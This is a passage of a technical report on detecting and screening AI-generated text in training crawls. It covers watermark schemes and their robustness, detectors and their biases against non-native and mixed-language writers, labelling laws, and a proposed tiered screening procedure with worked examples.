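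Anyone with the key can test a text without running the model. They rebuild the split at each position and count the green tokens. In *T* tokens of unmarked text, about γ*T* should be green by luck, and the test measures how many standard deviations the actual count lies above that:

*z* = (green tokens − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ)).

Suppose 130 of a text's 200 tokens are green and γ is 0.5. Then *z* = (130 − 100) / √50, or about 4.2. About one unmarked text in 90,000 would score that high. A developer using this cut-off on 10 billion unmarked pages would wrongly flag about 110,000 of them, a trivial loss. The calculation assumes that tokens behave like independent coin tosses. A page that repeats one phrase a hundred times also repeats its green tokens, so a careful tester counts each repeated sequence once.

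A watermark is much easier to detect in longer text. If 65 per cent of the tokens are green, as in the example, *z* equals 0.3√*T*. At 50 tokens *z* is 2.1, which about one in 60 unmarked texts would reach by chance, and at 800 tokens it is 8.5.

Editing weakens the watermark more than the number of changed words suggests, because each token also seeds the split for the next one. In the variants that *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) examines, the *h* preceding tokens seed the split, so a position keeps its signal only if it and those *h* tokens are all unchanged. If an editor replaces a random share *r* of the tokens, a fraction (1 − *r*)^(*h* + 1) of the signal remains. The expected scores for the 200-token text above are as follows.

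| Tokens replaced | *z* with a one-token window | *z* with a four-token window |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 10% | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| 25% | 2.4 | 1.0 |

A longer window makes it harder for outsiders to reconstruct the green lists by collecting a lot of output, but it also makes the watermark easier to break.

### Google's tournament

Green lists also change how often a model chooses particular words. Suppose it would normally continue a sentence with "grey" 90 per cent of the time and "overcast" 10 per cent. With a δ of 2, the chance of "overcast" is 45 per cent if only "overcast" is green, 1.5 per cent if only "grey" is green, and 10 per cent if both have the same colour. The average is about 17 per cent, so the watermark makes the rarer word more common.

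SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, can avoid this. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) explains how it works. The software uses several secret keys. For each key, it gives every candidate token a value *g* of 0 or 1, computed from the key, the preceding tokens and the candidate itself. The candidates are drawn from the model's ordinary probabilities and compete in a knockout tournament. In the first round, a token whose *g* is 1 under the first key beats a token whose *g* is 0, and ties are broken at random. The winners meet in the next round under the next key, and the model writes the overall winner.

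One round changes a token's probability from *p* to

*p*(1 + *g* − *ḡ*),

where *ḡ* is the average of *g* over all candidates, weighted by their probabilities. For "overcast", this gives 19 per cent if it alone has a *g* of 1, 1 per cent if "grey" alone does, and 10 per cent if they are equal. The average is exactly 10 per cent, as it was without the watermark. To test a text, the key holder recomputes the *g* values of its tokens and averages them. Unmarked text averages about a half, and marked text averages more.

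Google compared users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of watermarked and unwatermarked answers from its Gemini chatbot in ordinary use. The test covered about 20 million responses, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024), and the difference in ratings was not statistically significant. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, point out that Google ran the test itself, reported only totals, and used a setting in which equal quality follows from the design. Users' ratings also don't measure how often the detector would find the watermark after the text was published.

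Nemecek and colleagues tested watermark detection on two open models, using a threshold that wrongly flags 1 per cent of unmarked text. They detected the watermark in 39 per cent of 200-token prose passages and in 56 to 59 per cent of 400-token passages. They scored the text with a simple average, and a trained detector that Google distributes may do better. On computer code, detection was barely better than guessing, because programs are short and leave the model few choices. Between 25 and 31 per cent of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark.

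### What escapes a watermark

OpenAI announced its own watermark, textGrain, on 5 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports OpenAI's detection rates at a target of 1 per cent false alarms. The detector found the mark in about 80 per cent of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95 per cent of 400-token ones, and in substantially fewer passages on mathematics. These figures look much better than those of Nemecek and colleagues, but the models and subjects differ. OpenAI has given no figures for its own comparison with SynthID-Text.

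The same detector did badly on edited text. Swapping 10 per cent of the words in a 400-token text for synonyms cut detection from 92 to 66 per cent, and swapping 25 per cent cut it to 17 per cent, according to Fan (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, a Chinese news report based partly on an interview with textGrain's lead author. A window of several tokens would produce roughly this sort of decline. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, take it as settled that no watermark for free-form text can withstand an adversary who adapts to it.

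Translation can remove a watermark or add one. Running marked English text through an unmarked translation program removes the mark because the wording is new. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that when the company's model, Claude, translates a text, the translation carries a mark because Claude chose every word. Proofreading leaves little or nothing to detect, since nearly all the words are still the author's. A watermark is therefore evidence that a model processed the text. If a French orchard owner wrote an article and Claude translated it into English, a developer who deleted every marked page would lose the owner's observations, which are probably good training data.

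Open-weight models leave a larger gap in watermarking, because anyone who downloads one controls the software that chooses its tokens and can leave the watermark out. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) tested building the watermark into the weights by training a model on watermarked text until it produced the pattern on its own. This worked, but further training on ordinary text removed the pattern, and watermarks that barely distort the text took many more examples to learn. A forger could also use the method to train a model to imitate a provider's watermark, then publish damaging text that appears to come from that provider.

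Watermark screening misses AI-generated pages that were never marked and pages whose mark is no longer detectable, and these losses compound. Suppose 24 per cent of the pages in a crawl are AI-generated, 60 per cent of those come from models that mark their output, and the mark is still detectable on 60 per cent of the marked pages. A developer with every provider's detector could remove about 9 per cent of the crawl, but 17 per cent of the remaining pages would still be AI-generated. The result would be far worse for text from 2022 to mid-2026, because hardly any provider except Google marked its text in those years.

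### Who can read the marks

A developer does not have access to every provider's detector. Anthropic's is in private preview, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Regulators, the police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, schools and civil society groups can apply for access, as can some companies that must check their own Claude output. OpenAI gives access to approved researchers and expert organisations. Each company's detector looks only for that company's own mark. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published on 2 December 2026, describes another scheme, with a detection rate of 91 to 95 per cent at a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000.

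Outsiders have difficulty establishing whether a model watermarks its text at all. Desyatirikov tested Claude by asking it to write a sentence ending in a long number and then choose one of four fruits. If a secret key ties word choice to the preceding tokens, changing the number's last digit should shift the choice in the same direction regardless of the rest of the sentence. The standard version of this test found nothing in ten configurations on Claude Fable 5.1, although Anthropic lists that model as marked, possibly because the software skips any sequence that already appeared in the prompt, and the test put its sequence there.

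A redesigned test found a shift, but Fable refused 44 per cent of the requests, and the refusals were concentrated on particular digits. The result was inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance. Better evidence came by accident from another model, Claude Sonnet 5. In September 2026 it was not on Anthropic's list and showed almost no shift (0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1). By November Anthropic had added it to the list, and its shift on identical prompts was 0.47, in a pattern that closely matched Fable's. A watermark with shared keys is the most plausible explanation, though Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic added to the list in the same period, showed no shift.

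All this took thousands of prompts to a live model. Someone who has only a single web page could not use this method, and cannot check the page for a watermark without the key.

Each provider can, however, look for its own watermark in its own crawls. Hidden preferences pass most easily between models with a shared base, so a provider has the most reason to find text from its own models. It could also count its watermarks in a crawl and in the finished training set. Because unmarked pages rarely trigger the test, the ratio would be an unusually clean measure of enrichment, at least for that provider's text, as long as filters do not favour longer or less edited pages.

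### Traces in trained models

Researchers can test for a watermark in a language model trained on watermarked text, as well as in the text itself. Sander and colleagues (2024) showed in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* that a model fine-tuned on watermarked text picks up a faint version of the pattern, an effect they call radioactivity.

The trace arises because the key favours certain tokens after certain others, and a model that learns to predict marked text learns some of those preferences. The investigator has the suspect model produce or predict text and counts the green tokens. Even a tiny bias is detectable, since the investigator can collect as much output as they like. If the green share has risen only from 50 to 50.5 per cent, *z* is 0.01√*T*, and about 180,000 tokens give a *p*-value of 0.00001, meaning that a model that had never learned from marked text would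 produce so strong a result once in 100,000 tests. The count has to leave out repeated sequences, or the statistics are invalid.

In the main experiment reported in *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a model on synthetic instructions and answers. They detected traces of the watermark at a *p*-value below 0.00001 even when only 5 per cent of the training text was watermarked. The strength of the trace depended on the share of watermarked text, the robustness of the watermark and the fine-tuning method. Without a watermark, it was difficult in the most realistic conditions to tell whether a model had learned from another model's output.

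A provider that holds the key could use this to prove that somebody trained a model on its output. The test does not show which documents were used, whether the developer collected them on purpose, or whether they caused any harm. A negative result would not rule out such training, because later training on ordinary text can remove the pattern. Sander and colleagues also caution that the trace may be too weak to recognise text written by the second model.

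Evidence about accidental collection is even more limited. The 5 per cent figure applies to fine-tuning, which trains a model on a small amount of text after its main training. In pretraining, one provider's watermarked text would probably make up a smaller share of a far larger and more varied dataset. The low-distortion watermarks now in use may also be harder for models to learn than green-list watermarks.

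*Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (Cui, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to trace training data with invented facts. A site owner might publish several fluent passages about a pear variety that does not exist, and later ask a new model about it. A correct answer shows that the model learned from the site. Because the passages read like normal prose, filters that look for odd strings don't remove them, and anyone with ordinary access to the model can run the test. The trace was stronger when the passages were longer, more numerous and more varied in detail. However, the invented facts are misinformation, which a model could repeat to its users.

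Watermarks may also create their own feedback loop. Liu and Han found that a model's text quickly lost variety when every generation used the same random numbers. A weaker form of this would occur if a provider kept one key for years and trained each new model on a crawl full of its predecessors' output. The new model would learn the word choices the key favors, and the watermark would then reinforce them. Nobody appears to have tested whether the effect is large enough to matter. Changing the keys would weaken it, as would Mistral's method of spreading the output over several hidden keys.

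### Signed records

A signed record does not rely on statistics. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include camera and software companies. When a program creates or edits a picture, it writes a short statement of what it did and computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the content. It then signs both with a private cryptographic key and stores them in the file. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Anthropic attaches these records to files such as PNG and JPEG images and offers a free tool that reads them.

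The record is stored alongside the content, so converting the file, saving it again or taking a screenshot can discard it. This is why OpenAI also puts an invisible watermark in its images. The problem is worse for plain text, which is only a string of characters. When someone pastes three paragraphs from a chatbot's window into a website, the words (and perhaps the formatting) are copied, but there is no file to carry the record.

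Even if a website kept a record of where its text came from, the usual scrapers would lose it, along with any publisher's "produced with AI" footer. Developers could change their scrapers to store labels next to the text with little effort, but they have little reason to do so until labels are common.

### What the law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. The European Commission confirms on its code of practice page that this duty covers plain text. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems put on the market on or after that date, and since 2 December 2026 to older ones. An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July set the later date. Fines can reach €15 million or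 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to another law firm, Faegre Drinker (2026).

The Act requires providers to make their marks effective, interoperable, robust and reliable only as far as is technically feasible, taking into account cost, the type of content and the state of the art. It exempts systems that only help with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's input. It does not require anyone to mark text generated before 2 August 2026.

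On 10 June 2026 the Commission published the final version of a voluntary code that fills in the details of the marking duty, according to *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). About 190 organisations have signed it, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Signatories can rely on the code to show that they comply with the duty, according to Ropes & Gray. The code commits them to provide detectors, but the access rules that Anthropic and OpenAI have chosen do not list people who build training sets. Detectors must also be interoperable from 2 February 2027, PPC Land reports. This requirement could help dataset builders more than the marking duty itself, depending on how the signatories carry it out.

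Providers also differ in where they mark text. Anthropic marks it worldwide. OpenAI is marking eligible ChatGPT and Codex text only in the EU, and lets business customers who use its models through their own software decide whether to mark the output. Much of the OpenAI text that a crawler collects from American sites will therefore be unmarked, without any breach of European law.

China's rules on labelling AI-generated content took effect on 1 September 2025 and also cover text. Providers must generally add a visible notice at the beginning, the end or a suitable point in between, and put a hidden label in the metadata of any file. The rules encourage digital watermarks but do not require them. Online platforms must check for the hidden labels and tell readers when they find one. A dataset builder can read a visible notice without special tools, as long as whoever posted the text kept it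 and the scraper did not remove it. Users can ask a provider for text without the notice, but they then become responsible for labelling it.

California's AI Transparency Act requires providers with more than a million monthly users to put hidden marks in images, video and audio, and to offer a free public tool for detecting them. The legislature delayed its start from January to 2 August 2026. The Act doesn't cover text, so it doesn't help with sorting web pages.

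| Law | Covers plain text | Usual mark on text | Can a dataset builder read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Yes | Hidden watermark | Only with the provider's detector |
| China's labelling rules | Yes | Visible notice | Yes, if the notice is still there |
| California's AI Transparency Act | No | None | No |

### Text from before late 2022

Using old archives requires no cooperation from anyone. A page that Common Crawl saved in 2019 cannot contain ChatGPT's output, although it may contain older machine text, such as an automatic translation or spam.

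People often compare these archives with steel made before the first nuclear test, in July 1945. Steelmakers blow air or oxygen through molten iron, and after 1945 the air carried traces of radioactive fallout that ended up in the metal. Physicists who needed very sensitive radiation detectors built them with older steel, some of it from sunken warships. A treaty ended most open-air tests in 1963, the fallout decayed, and new steel is now clean enough for nearly all purposes.

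Any number of models can train on the same archive, whereas a shipyard can use a steel plate only once. But the air recovered within decades because governments stopped the tests, and people are still publishing AI-generated text. Text from 2022 also goes out of date, while steel from 1940 is as strong as it ever was. A model trained only on the old crawls would not know that the EU added endocrine disruptors to its chemical hazard rules in 2023, or anything else from the past four years, though it could still explain things that change little, such as how to prune an apple tree.

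Developers can also use old crawls to date newer pages. If a paragraph in an August 2026 crawl also appears word for word in a 2019 crawl, no recent model wrote it. Pew's figures imply that about three-quarters of English pages in the crawl may be older than ChatGPT. The method could clear a large part of the web, though less than three-quarters, because the crawler never saved every page and owners revise what they have written. Either a person or a model may have written a page without a match. The date has to come from the archive, because a site can put any date on a post and an old address such as CGS.org can later host machine-written text.

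A clean date is no guarantee of good content either, since errors such as "vegetative electron microscopy" were online before ChatGPT.

The steel comparison suggests a more modest use for the archives, as a reference for checking measuring tools. Steel salvaged from warships went into instruments whose readings a little contamination would have spoiled, rather than into large structures such as bridges. Visokay and colleagues similarly used old crawls to check Open Pangram, though a check based on old text becomes less accurate as people's writing changes.

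## A screening procedure for text, worked through on three cases

Watermarks, detectors and old crawls give evidence about where a text came from, but a developer also has to decide what to do with the text. No regulator or AI company appears to have a procedure for this that follows the chemical model, so the one below was constructed for this report. It uses the two tiers of REACH, in which cheap tests identify suspect substances and expensive tests confirm or clear them, but replaces the chemical tests with measurements that researchers already make on text.

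The procedure screens text in batches, such as a website, a purchased dataset or a few thousand pages from one crawl. A single page usually has too little effect on a model to measure, and detectors are far more reliable on 15 pages from a site than on one.

### The screening tier

| Indicator | What the developer checks in a sample of the batch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Watermarks, AI labels, matches in crawls from before late 2022 | Most text has no mark, and each provider controls its own detector |
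| Detector score | Share of pages flagged, corrected for errors on similar human text | Cheap detectors miss the newest models |
| Site type | Advertising, shared owners, sudden growth in output | Many human sites look the same |
| Duplication | Copied passages, repeated openings and phrases | Contracts and computer code repeat themselves for good reasons |
| Expected lifetime | Age of the domain, links to it, copies in saved crawls | A short life online does not remove saved copies |

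Some of these clues are weak. In a study by He and Govindan, Google's AdSense advertising appeared on 16.9 per cent of machine-written sites and 12.1 per cent of others. If 20 per cent of all sites were machine-written, finding AdSense on one would raise the probability that it was machine-written to only 26 per cent. Growth in output is a stronger clue. The study also examined sites that had published regularly before ChatGPT's release and still appeared in Bing's results. The Internet Archive captured 2.3 times as many new pages after the release as before on the median machine-written site, and 0.7 times as many on the median other site.

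A chemical that does badly in screening is only a suspect, and the same should hold for text. A suspect batch goes on to the training tier. A developer who does not want to pay for that test can leave the batch out, just as a company may treat its substance as a PBT without testing it. A good result gives less assurance than it does in chemistry, because text that people wrote can also do harm.

### SynthSentry

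The closest published equivalent of a screening tier comes from Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*. Their program scores a whole corpus, or a section of one, without knowing which model might have written it. It uses three statistics:

1. Lexical diversity is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. Model output tends to have less of it.
2. The n-gram tail describes how steeply frequency falls from the commonest short word sequences to the rarest. Model output tends to have fewer rare sequences, so the fall is steeper.
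3. Cross-model variance measures how far three small language models disagree about how predictable a document is. They tend to agree more about text that a model wrote.

The program averages each statistic over the corpus, leaving out extreme documents, and compares the averages with those of a reference sample from before AI-generated text was common. Let *f* be the list of three averages, μ its mean in clean text, and Σ its covariance there, which records how much the statistics vary and how far they move together. The score is the Mahalanobis distance:

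*s* = √((*f* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f* − μ)).

If the statistics varied independently, the score would be an ordinary distance measured in standard deviations, so deviations of 2, 1 and 1 would give √6, or about 2.4. Including the covariance keeps the score from counting the same deviation twice. Two statistics that are each 2 standard deviations low together give 2.8 if they are independent, but only 2.1 if their correlation is 0.8, because a low value of one usually comes with a low value of the other.

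The cut-off is supposed to flag only 5 per cent of clean text. When Myakala and colleagues set it using the same 15 documents that had set the reference, it flagged 21 per cent of clean legal, clinical and encyclopedic texts. They then used a bootstrap. They drew many random samples from a separate pool of clean documents, scored each sample, and set the cut-off at the score that only 5 per cent exceeded. The new cut-off flagged 4 to 7 per cent of clean text across six kinds of writing. Each rate comes from 90 results, so the range is four to six false alarms. Except for the computer code, the "human" documents came from templates.

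The team also tested whether contamination does damage and whether removing suspicious sections repairs it. They mixed documents stating eight invented facts into a small corpus that was 70 per cent contamination, and fine-tuned a small model on it. The model recalled all eight facts when the contamination came from templates, and seven when a small language model had written it. The team then removed sections from the corpus, starting with the most suspicious. Removing up to 60 per cent of the corpus did not change recall. At 75 per cent, recall fell to six facts with the template contamination and five with the model-written contamination, because the pruning had begun to delete the facts.

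Contamination had not reduced the model's accuracy, so the screen had no loss to repair. Myakala and colleagues attribute this to their experiment's design. The corpus had only 37 short sections, so the model saw each fact often enough to memorise it regardless of the surrounding text. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that contamination is harmless, but it does show how a screen that removes too much can cause the damage it was meant to prevent.

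Other results are equally provisional. Lexical diversity alone tracked the level of contamination slightly better than the full score did (rank correlations of 0.97 and 0.93), probably because the contamination in that test consisted of six repetitive templates. The score separated clean documents from text generated by four small models fairly well, but each test had only 12 documents of each kind. Nobody has tried the score on a leading model's output or compared it with averaging Binoculars scores over a corpus. The score is also slow to compute, because on a single processor core the cross-model comparison would take five to ten months per billion tokens, while the word statistics would take less than three hours. Running the comparison only on borderline sections saved about 62 per cent of the time, and graphics processors would save much more.

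### Deleting whatever a detector flags

A developer could skip the training tier and delete every page a detector flags. For example, the crawl might contain a billion pages, 24 per cent of them AI-generated, and the detector might have a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.99.

| | AI-generated pages | Human pages |
|---|---|---|
| In the crawl | 240 million | 760 million |
| Deleted | 204 million | 7.6 million |
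| Left | 36 million | 752.4 million |

AI-generated pages make up about 4.6 per cent of the remaining pages, so the enrichment ratio of this step is 0.19. That reduction seems worth the loss of 1 per cent of the human pages.

Both error rates are optimistic for a cheap detector. If new models wrote half of the AI-generated pages and the detector missed all of those, 138 million AI-generated pages would remain, making up 15.5 per cent of the pages kept. With the sensitivity of 0.72 and specificity of 0.955 that Visokay and colleagues measured for Open Pangram on English text, 8.5 per cent of the pages kept would be AI-generated, and the developer would lose 34 million human-written pages.

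Ordinary cleaning rules already discard more than half of a crawl, so losing another 1 per cent at random would hardly matter. The harm depends on whether the discarded text is concentrated among particular writers or subjects.

### Whose pages disappear

The best-known evidence concerns people writing in a second language. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) includes a 2023 experiment in which seven detectors wrongly flagged more than half of a set of essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, but almost none by American eighth-graders. The TOEFL essays that all seven flagged had unusually low perplexity, presumably because the writers had smaller vocabularies. After ChatGPT improved the word choice, the essays were less likely to be flagged, even though a model had now helped write them.

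Later studies find smaller gaps. In *BAID*, Basu, Zhang and Raheja (2025) ran four open detectors on school essays. One of them, Desklib, wrongly flagged 23 per cent of essays by English learners and 15 per cent of the others, and the other three showed gaps of 2 to 6 percentage points in the same direction. At Desklib's rates, if learners wrote a tenth of the human pages, they would account for about 15 per cent of the human pages wrongly removed. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a test of sixteen systems that also labelled learners' essays as machine-written more often, but *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) cites results in which carefully developed detectors were not biased against non-native writers.

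Length may explain part of the disagreement. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) says that the detection company Turnitin reported a significant gap only for texts under 300 words. Turnitin was describing its own product. Its result is also less reassuring for the web than for essays, because about 46 per cent of the pages Visokay and colleagues counted in August 2026 had fewer than 300 words.

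Whether a text is flagged as AI-generated can depend more on the detector than on the writer. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 detectors on about 105,000 documents that non-native speakers had sent to an English editing service before ChatGPT was in common use. Binoculars flagged almost none, Fast-DetectGPT 25 per cent and a RoBERTa classifier 93 per cent. The researchers used the same cut-off for every detector, which probably explains the most extreme rates, and had no documents by native speakers for comparison.

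Each document also had a version corrected by a native-speaking editor. Editing cut false alarms from 16.7 to 7.6 per cent for the MAGE detector but raised them from 25.2 to 31.6 per cent for Fast-DetectGPT, so no simple rule about "non-native style" fits both. Binoculars looks like the fairest choice here, but it is also the detector that misses text from the newest models.

Detectors can do much worse in other languages. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) reports that one public detector flagged 81.4 per cent of human passages in Kazakh and rated them as more machine-like than the machine-written ones. A simple classifier built on Kazakh text, using features such as sentence length and punctuation, caught 79 per cent of machine text from familiar sources, with a false-alarm rate of 2.2 per cent. A developer would need to calibrate the screen separately for each language, which requires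 old human text in each.

Deleting flagged pages may remove more human-written pages that mix languages than any other kind. In August 2026, 35.9 per cent of the pages Visokay and colleagues counted were only in English, and 25 per cent combined English with another language. Open Pangram wrongly flagged 4.5 per cent of old English-only pages and 28.5 per cent of old mixed ones. If those rates still hold, deleting flagged pages from a crawl of a billion would remove about 11 million human-written pages in English and 57 million mixed ones. Page templates seem to cause many of these errors, so the pages may belong to hotels and city councils as often as to second-language writers.

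A person can also write a text and use a model to correct or translate it. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged 64 to 80 per cent of lightly AI-edited research abstracts, and GPTZero 38 to 49 per cent. Both detectors have a separate label for mixed authorship. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very few false alarms when only the "AI" label counted, and many more when "mixed" counted too. A developer who wants to keep human knowledge in the training data should act only on the "AI" label.

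### The training tier

The training tier ignores authorship and measures what a batch does to a model:

1. The developer puts together a small version of the planned training set, without the batch, and trains several small models on it from different random starting points.
2. They train as many again with the batch replacing an equal amount of the other text, and as many with the batch added.
3. They compare all the models' average loss on unseen human text, their answers on subjects that few pages cover, and the strength of any traits of concern, such as a gender gap.
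4. They reject the batch, or lower its share, if any result is worse by more than a margin they set beforehand.

The margins have to be realistic. With 1,000 questions on rare subjects and accuracy near 40 per cent, chance alone can shift the difference between two models by about 2 percentage points. A loss of 5 points would probably be visible, but a loss of 1 point would not.

Small models are a fair guide to how training data will affect large ones. *DataDecide* (2025) compared 25 training corpora and found that results from 150-million-parameter models correctly predicted which of two corpora would be better for a 1-billion-parameter model about 80 per cent of the time. In *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025), changes to the data generally had similar effects on small and large models, and the prediction failed mainly when the small model was about 370 times smaller. By that measure,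 a 150-million-parameter model is too small to predict the effects on one with 55 billion. The screen must also detect smaller differences than either study did, since adding one batch usually changes a training set much less than switching to a different corpus.

Training settings can reverse the result. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a small GPT-2 model on two versions of the DCLM dataset, the original and a more strictly deduplicated one. The original gave better results at one learning rate, which sets how much the model is adjusted after each batch of predictions. The stricter version gave better results at a slightly higher rate.

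A simplified calculation shows why. After one step at learning rate η, the error changes by roughly

−η*a* + η²*b*/2,

where *a* measures how well the data point the model towards the test text and *b* how sharply the error curves along the way. Suppose one dataset has *a* = 1 and *b* = 4, and another has *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 1. At η = 0.05 the first lowers the error more (0.045 against 0.039), but at η = 0.2 the second does (0.14 against 0.12). Very small steps leave only *a*, which describes the data better. When Wang and colleagues trained small models this way on 23 datasets, the ranking correlated at more than 0.95 with that of 1-billion-parameter models whose settings they had tuned for each dataset.

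Their method ranks datasets by average loss, and a model trained in such tiny steps may be unable to answer questions about rare subjects. A partial remedy is to record the probability the model gives to the right answer instead of counting correct answers. *DataDecide* found that measures of this kind made several standard benchmarks more than 80 per cent predictable with 0.01 per cent of the larger models' computing power.

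A small run should also repeat its data as often as the large one will. Yu and colleagues found that filtering a crawl with the rules behind the C4 dataset helped a 400-million-parameter model but hurt a 1.4-billion-parameter one. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the smaller model scored 0.137 with filtering and 0.133 without, while the larger scored 0.214 with filtering and 0.225 without. The rules leave so little text that the larger model had to repeat it more than five times, which may explain its lower score.

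### Three batches and two kinds of verdict

A developer who judges text by its origin would leave out all three batches below, but judging by effect would probably change the decision for two of them.

| Batch | Verdict by origin | Probable verdict by tested effect |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited AI how-to pages on advertising sites | Leave out | Leave out, or keep a small sample |
| Web pages that a model rephrased for training | Leave out | Use for part of the training set |
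| Computer-checked proofs written by a model | Leave out | Use, after checking for overlap with tests |

**How-to pages.** One example is a group of 18 sites that He and Govindan found sharing an advertising account. Each site covers one narrow subject, such as eggs, in 8,358 to 26,316 posts, all credited to an invented author with an AI-generated portrait. Bing's top 20 results included at least one machine-written site for 63.5 per cent of 10,000 how-to searches.

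The sites would fail the screening tier on detector score, shared ownership and volume. Nobody has trained models with and without them, but average loss would probably not change, since 290,000 posts are a tiny part of a web-scale training set. The danger is to single subjects. If a training set had 5,000 human pages about eggs, a site with 26,316 posts would supply 84 per cent of everything on the subject, including its mistakes. The training tier would therefore have to include questions about eggs. The screening tier should also count pages per subject, which none of its five indicators does.

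Rejecting such sites seems right on either ground, but a rule based on origin would cover many more sites. He and Govindan also classified the sites of many ordinary businesses, including plumbers and health clinics, as machine-written. An AI-generated page may be the only public description of what a small clinic offers.

**Rephrased pages.** The developer made this batch, so its origin is known. Text like this can improve a model when it makes up part of the training data. Yu and colleagues' largest model trained on ReScraper's partly rewritten output scored 0.304 on tests of world knowledge, against 0.290 for the best competing method. On common sense it scored 0.380, against 0.389 for the best competitor. The batch passes on average performance, with a small doubt about common sense.

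The world knowledge tests mostly cover facts that many pages state, so the results don't show whether rare knowledge survives rewriting. A rewriting model may drop the aside about a pear tree that nobody else recorded. The developer can reduce that risk by keeping the original pages in the mixture and testing for facts that appear in only one or two of them.

**Checked proofs.** Suppose a model writes thousands of proofs in Lean, a language for mathematics whose kernel, a small program, checks that every step follows from the rules. The project's web page names the model, so the origin is clear. The proofs are repetitive, like computer code, and people will keep them for decades. They look worse than the egg posts on origin, duplication and lifetime.

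None of this bears on whether the proofs are correct. Myakala and colleagues note that remedies for model collapse often depend on a verifier, which someone screening a mixed corpus rarely has. Here, anyone can check the proofs by running the kernel again. A mathematician should still read the formal statements, because the check does not establish that they mean what their author intended, and a mistake in a definition can make a theorem trivially true. The proofs could also inflate test scores, as human-written proofs could.

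### What ordinary quality filtering leaves out

Most developers filter their crawls for quality without checking who wrote each page, and these filters would treat the three batches quite differently. The pages that He and Govindan used to identify their how-to sites had all passed a real training filter, because the two scored only pages that meet the quality rules of Dolma, an open training dataset. Rephrased pages also tend to score well, but a filter that checks for punctuation at the ends of lines might well reject the proofs.

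Quality filters score each page separately, so they can pass 26,000 clear, well-organised posts about eggs without detecting how many there are. Similarly, Myakala and colleagues would use their score alongside the quality filter because such a filter lets fluent synthetic text through. They would calculate it after deduplication so that plain copies do not distort the count of rare phrases.

The training tier would add the most, and it works just as well on human text. It would catch a cleaning rule that makes a model worse, as C4's did at 1.4 billion parameters, and it would test for rare knowledge and unwanted traits, which quality scores don't measure. Asking about origin adds less, but it helps a developer choose which batches to put through an expensive test. It matters most for the output of the developer's own earlier models, which is the most likely to pass on hidden preferences.

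## Where text differs from a pollutant

A developer should probably treat the egg posts, the rephrased pages and the Lean proofs differently, even though all of them are AI-generated text, whereas two samples of DDT can be treated alike. Text differs from chemicals in three other ways that affect the case for screening: developers can retrain their models, they choose the training data, and models can reproduce text they were trained on.

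### What a test can settle

A DDT molecule has the same structure in every river, so a laboratory can measure how long DDT lasts and how strongly it builds up in fish, and a regulator in another country can rely on the result. A chemical's surroundings still matter. REACH sets separate half-life limits for different environments, and Cousins and colleagues warn that a persistent chemical may act in a mixture with chemicals released years later. But a chemist can specify the conditions, repeat the test and expect the same result.

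The advice "prune pear trees in March" may be good in one climate and bad in another, and its effect on a model depends on how many other pages discuss pears. Even which of two large datasets is better for training can depend on the learning rate.

Cofone, Strandburg and Tilmes (2026), in *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law*, make a similar point about synthetic data of all kinds, including patient records and pictures of stop signs. They argue that the risk depends less on whether data are synthetic than on how people made them, what they use them for, and whether the makers' assumptions about the world are correct. Data simulated from the rules of a game can be reliable even if nobody collected any real examples, while data built on real records can mislead. Amazon once trained a program on past CVs, mostly from men, to rank job applicants, and it marked women down. Adding invented CVs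 modelled on the women Amazon had hired might not have fixed this, because biased hiring could have made those women unrepresentative of the women who would do well.

One reply is that regulators can judge related chemicals as a group without knowing everything about each molecule. Cousins and colleagues' examples are whole classes, such as the PFASs, or "forever chemicals". Every PFAS either is very stable or turns into something that is, largely because the carbon-fluorine bond takes so much energy to break. Regulators can therefore predict persistence from knowing that a chemical is a PFAS.

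"AI-generated" is too broad a class for tests of one sample to predict the effects of another. In the experiments by Kang and colleagues, the same model wrote the rephrased pages that helped and the textbook chapters that did harm at high doses. Narrower classes, defined by the generator, its instructions, its source material and any independent check on the output, work better. A developer who commissions synthetic data knows these details and can test one batch to learn about the next.

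A developer who finds the text in a crawl usually doesn't know how it was produced, and has to group it more crudely, such as by website. These groups can also change without notice. A test of sites made with Wix's AI builder in August 2026 would have been little guide to the sites it made after the September overhaul, whereas a finding about PCBs from 1970 still applies to PCBs. Group testing therefore works for text whose method of production is known and stable. For other text, results soon go out of date, and nobody could compile a lasting list of harmful texts like the lists of restricted chemicals.

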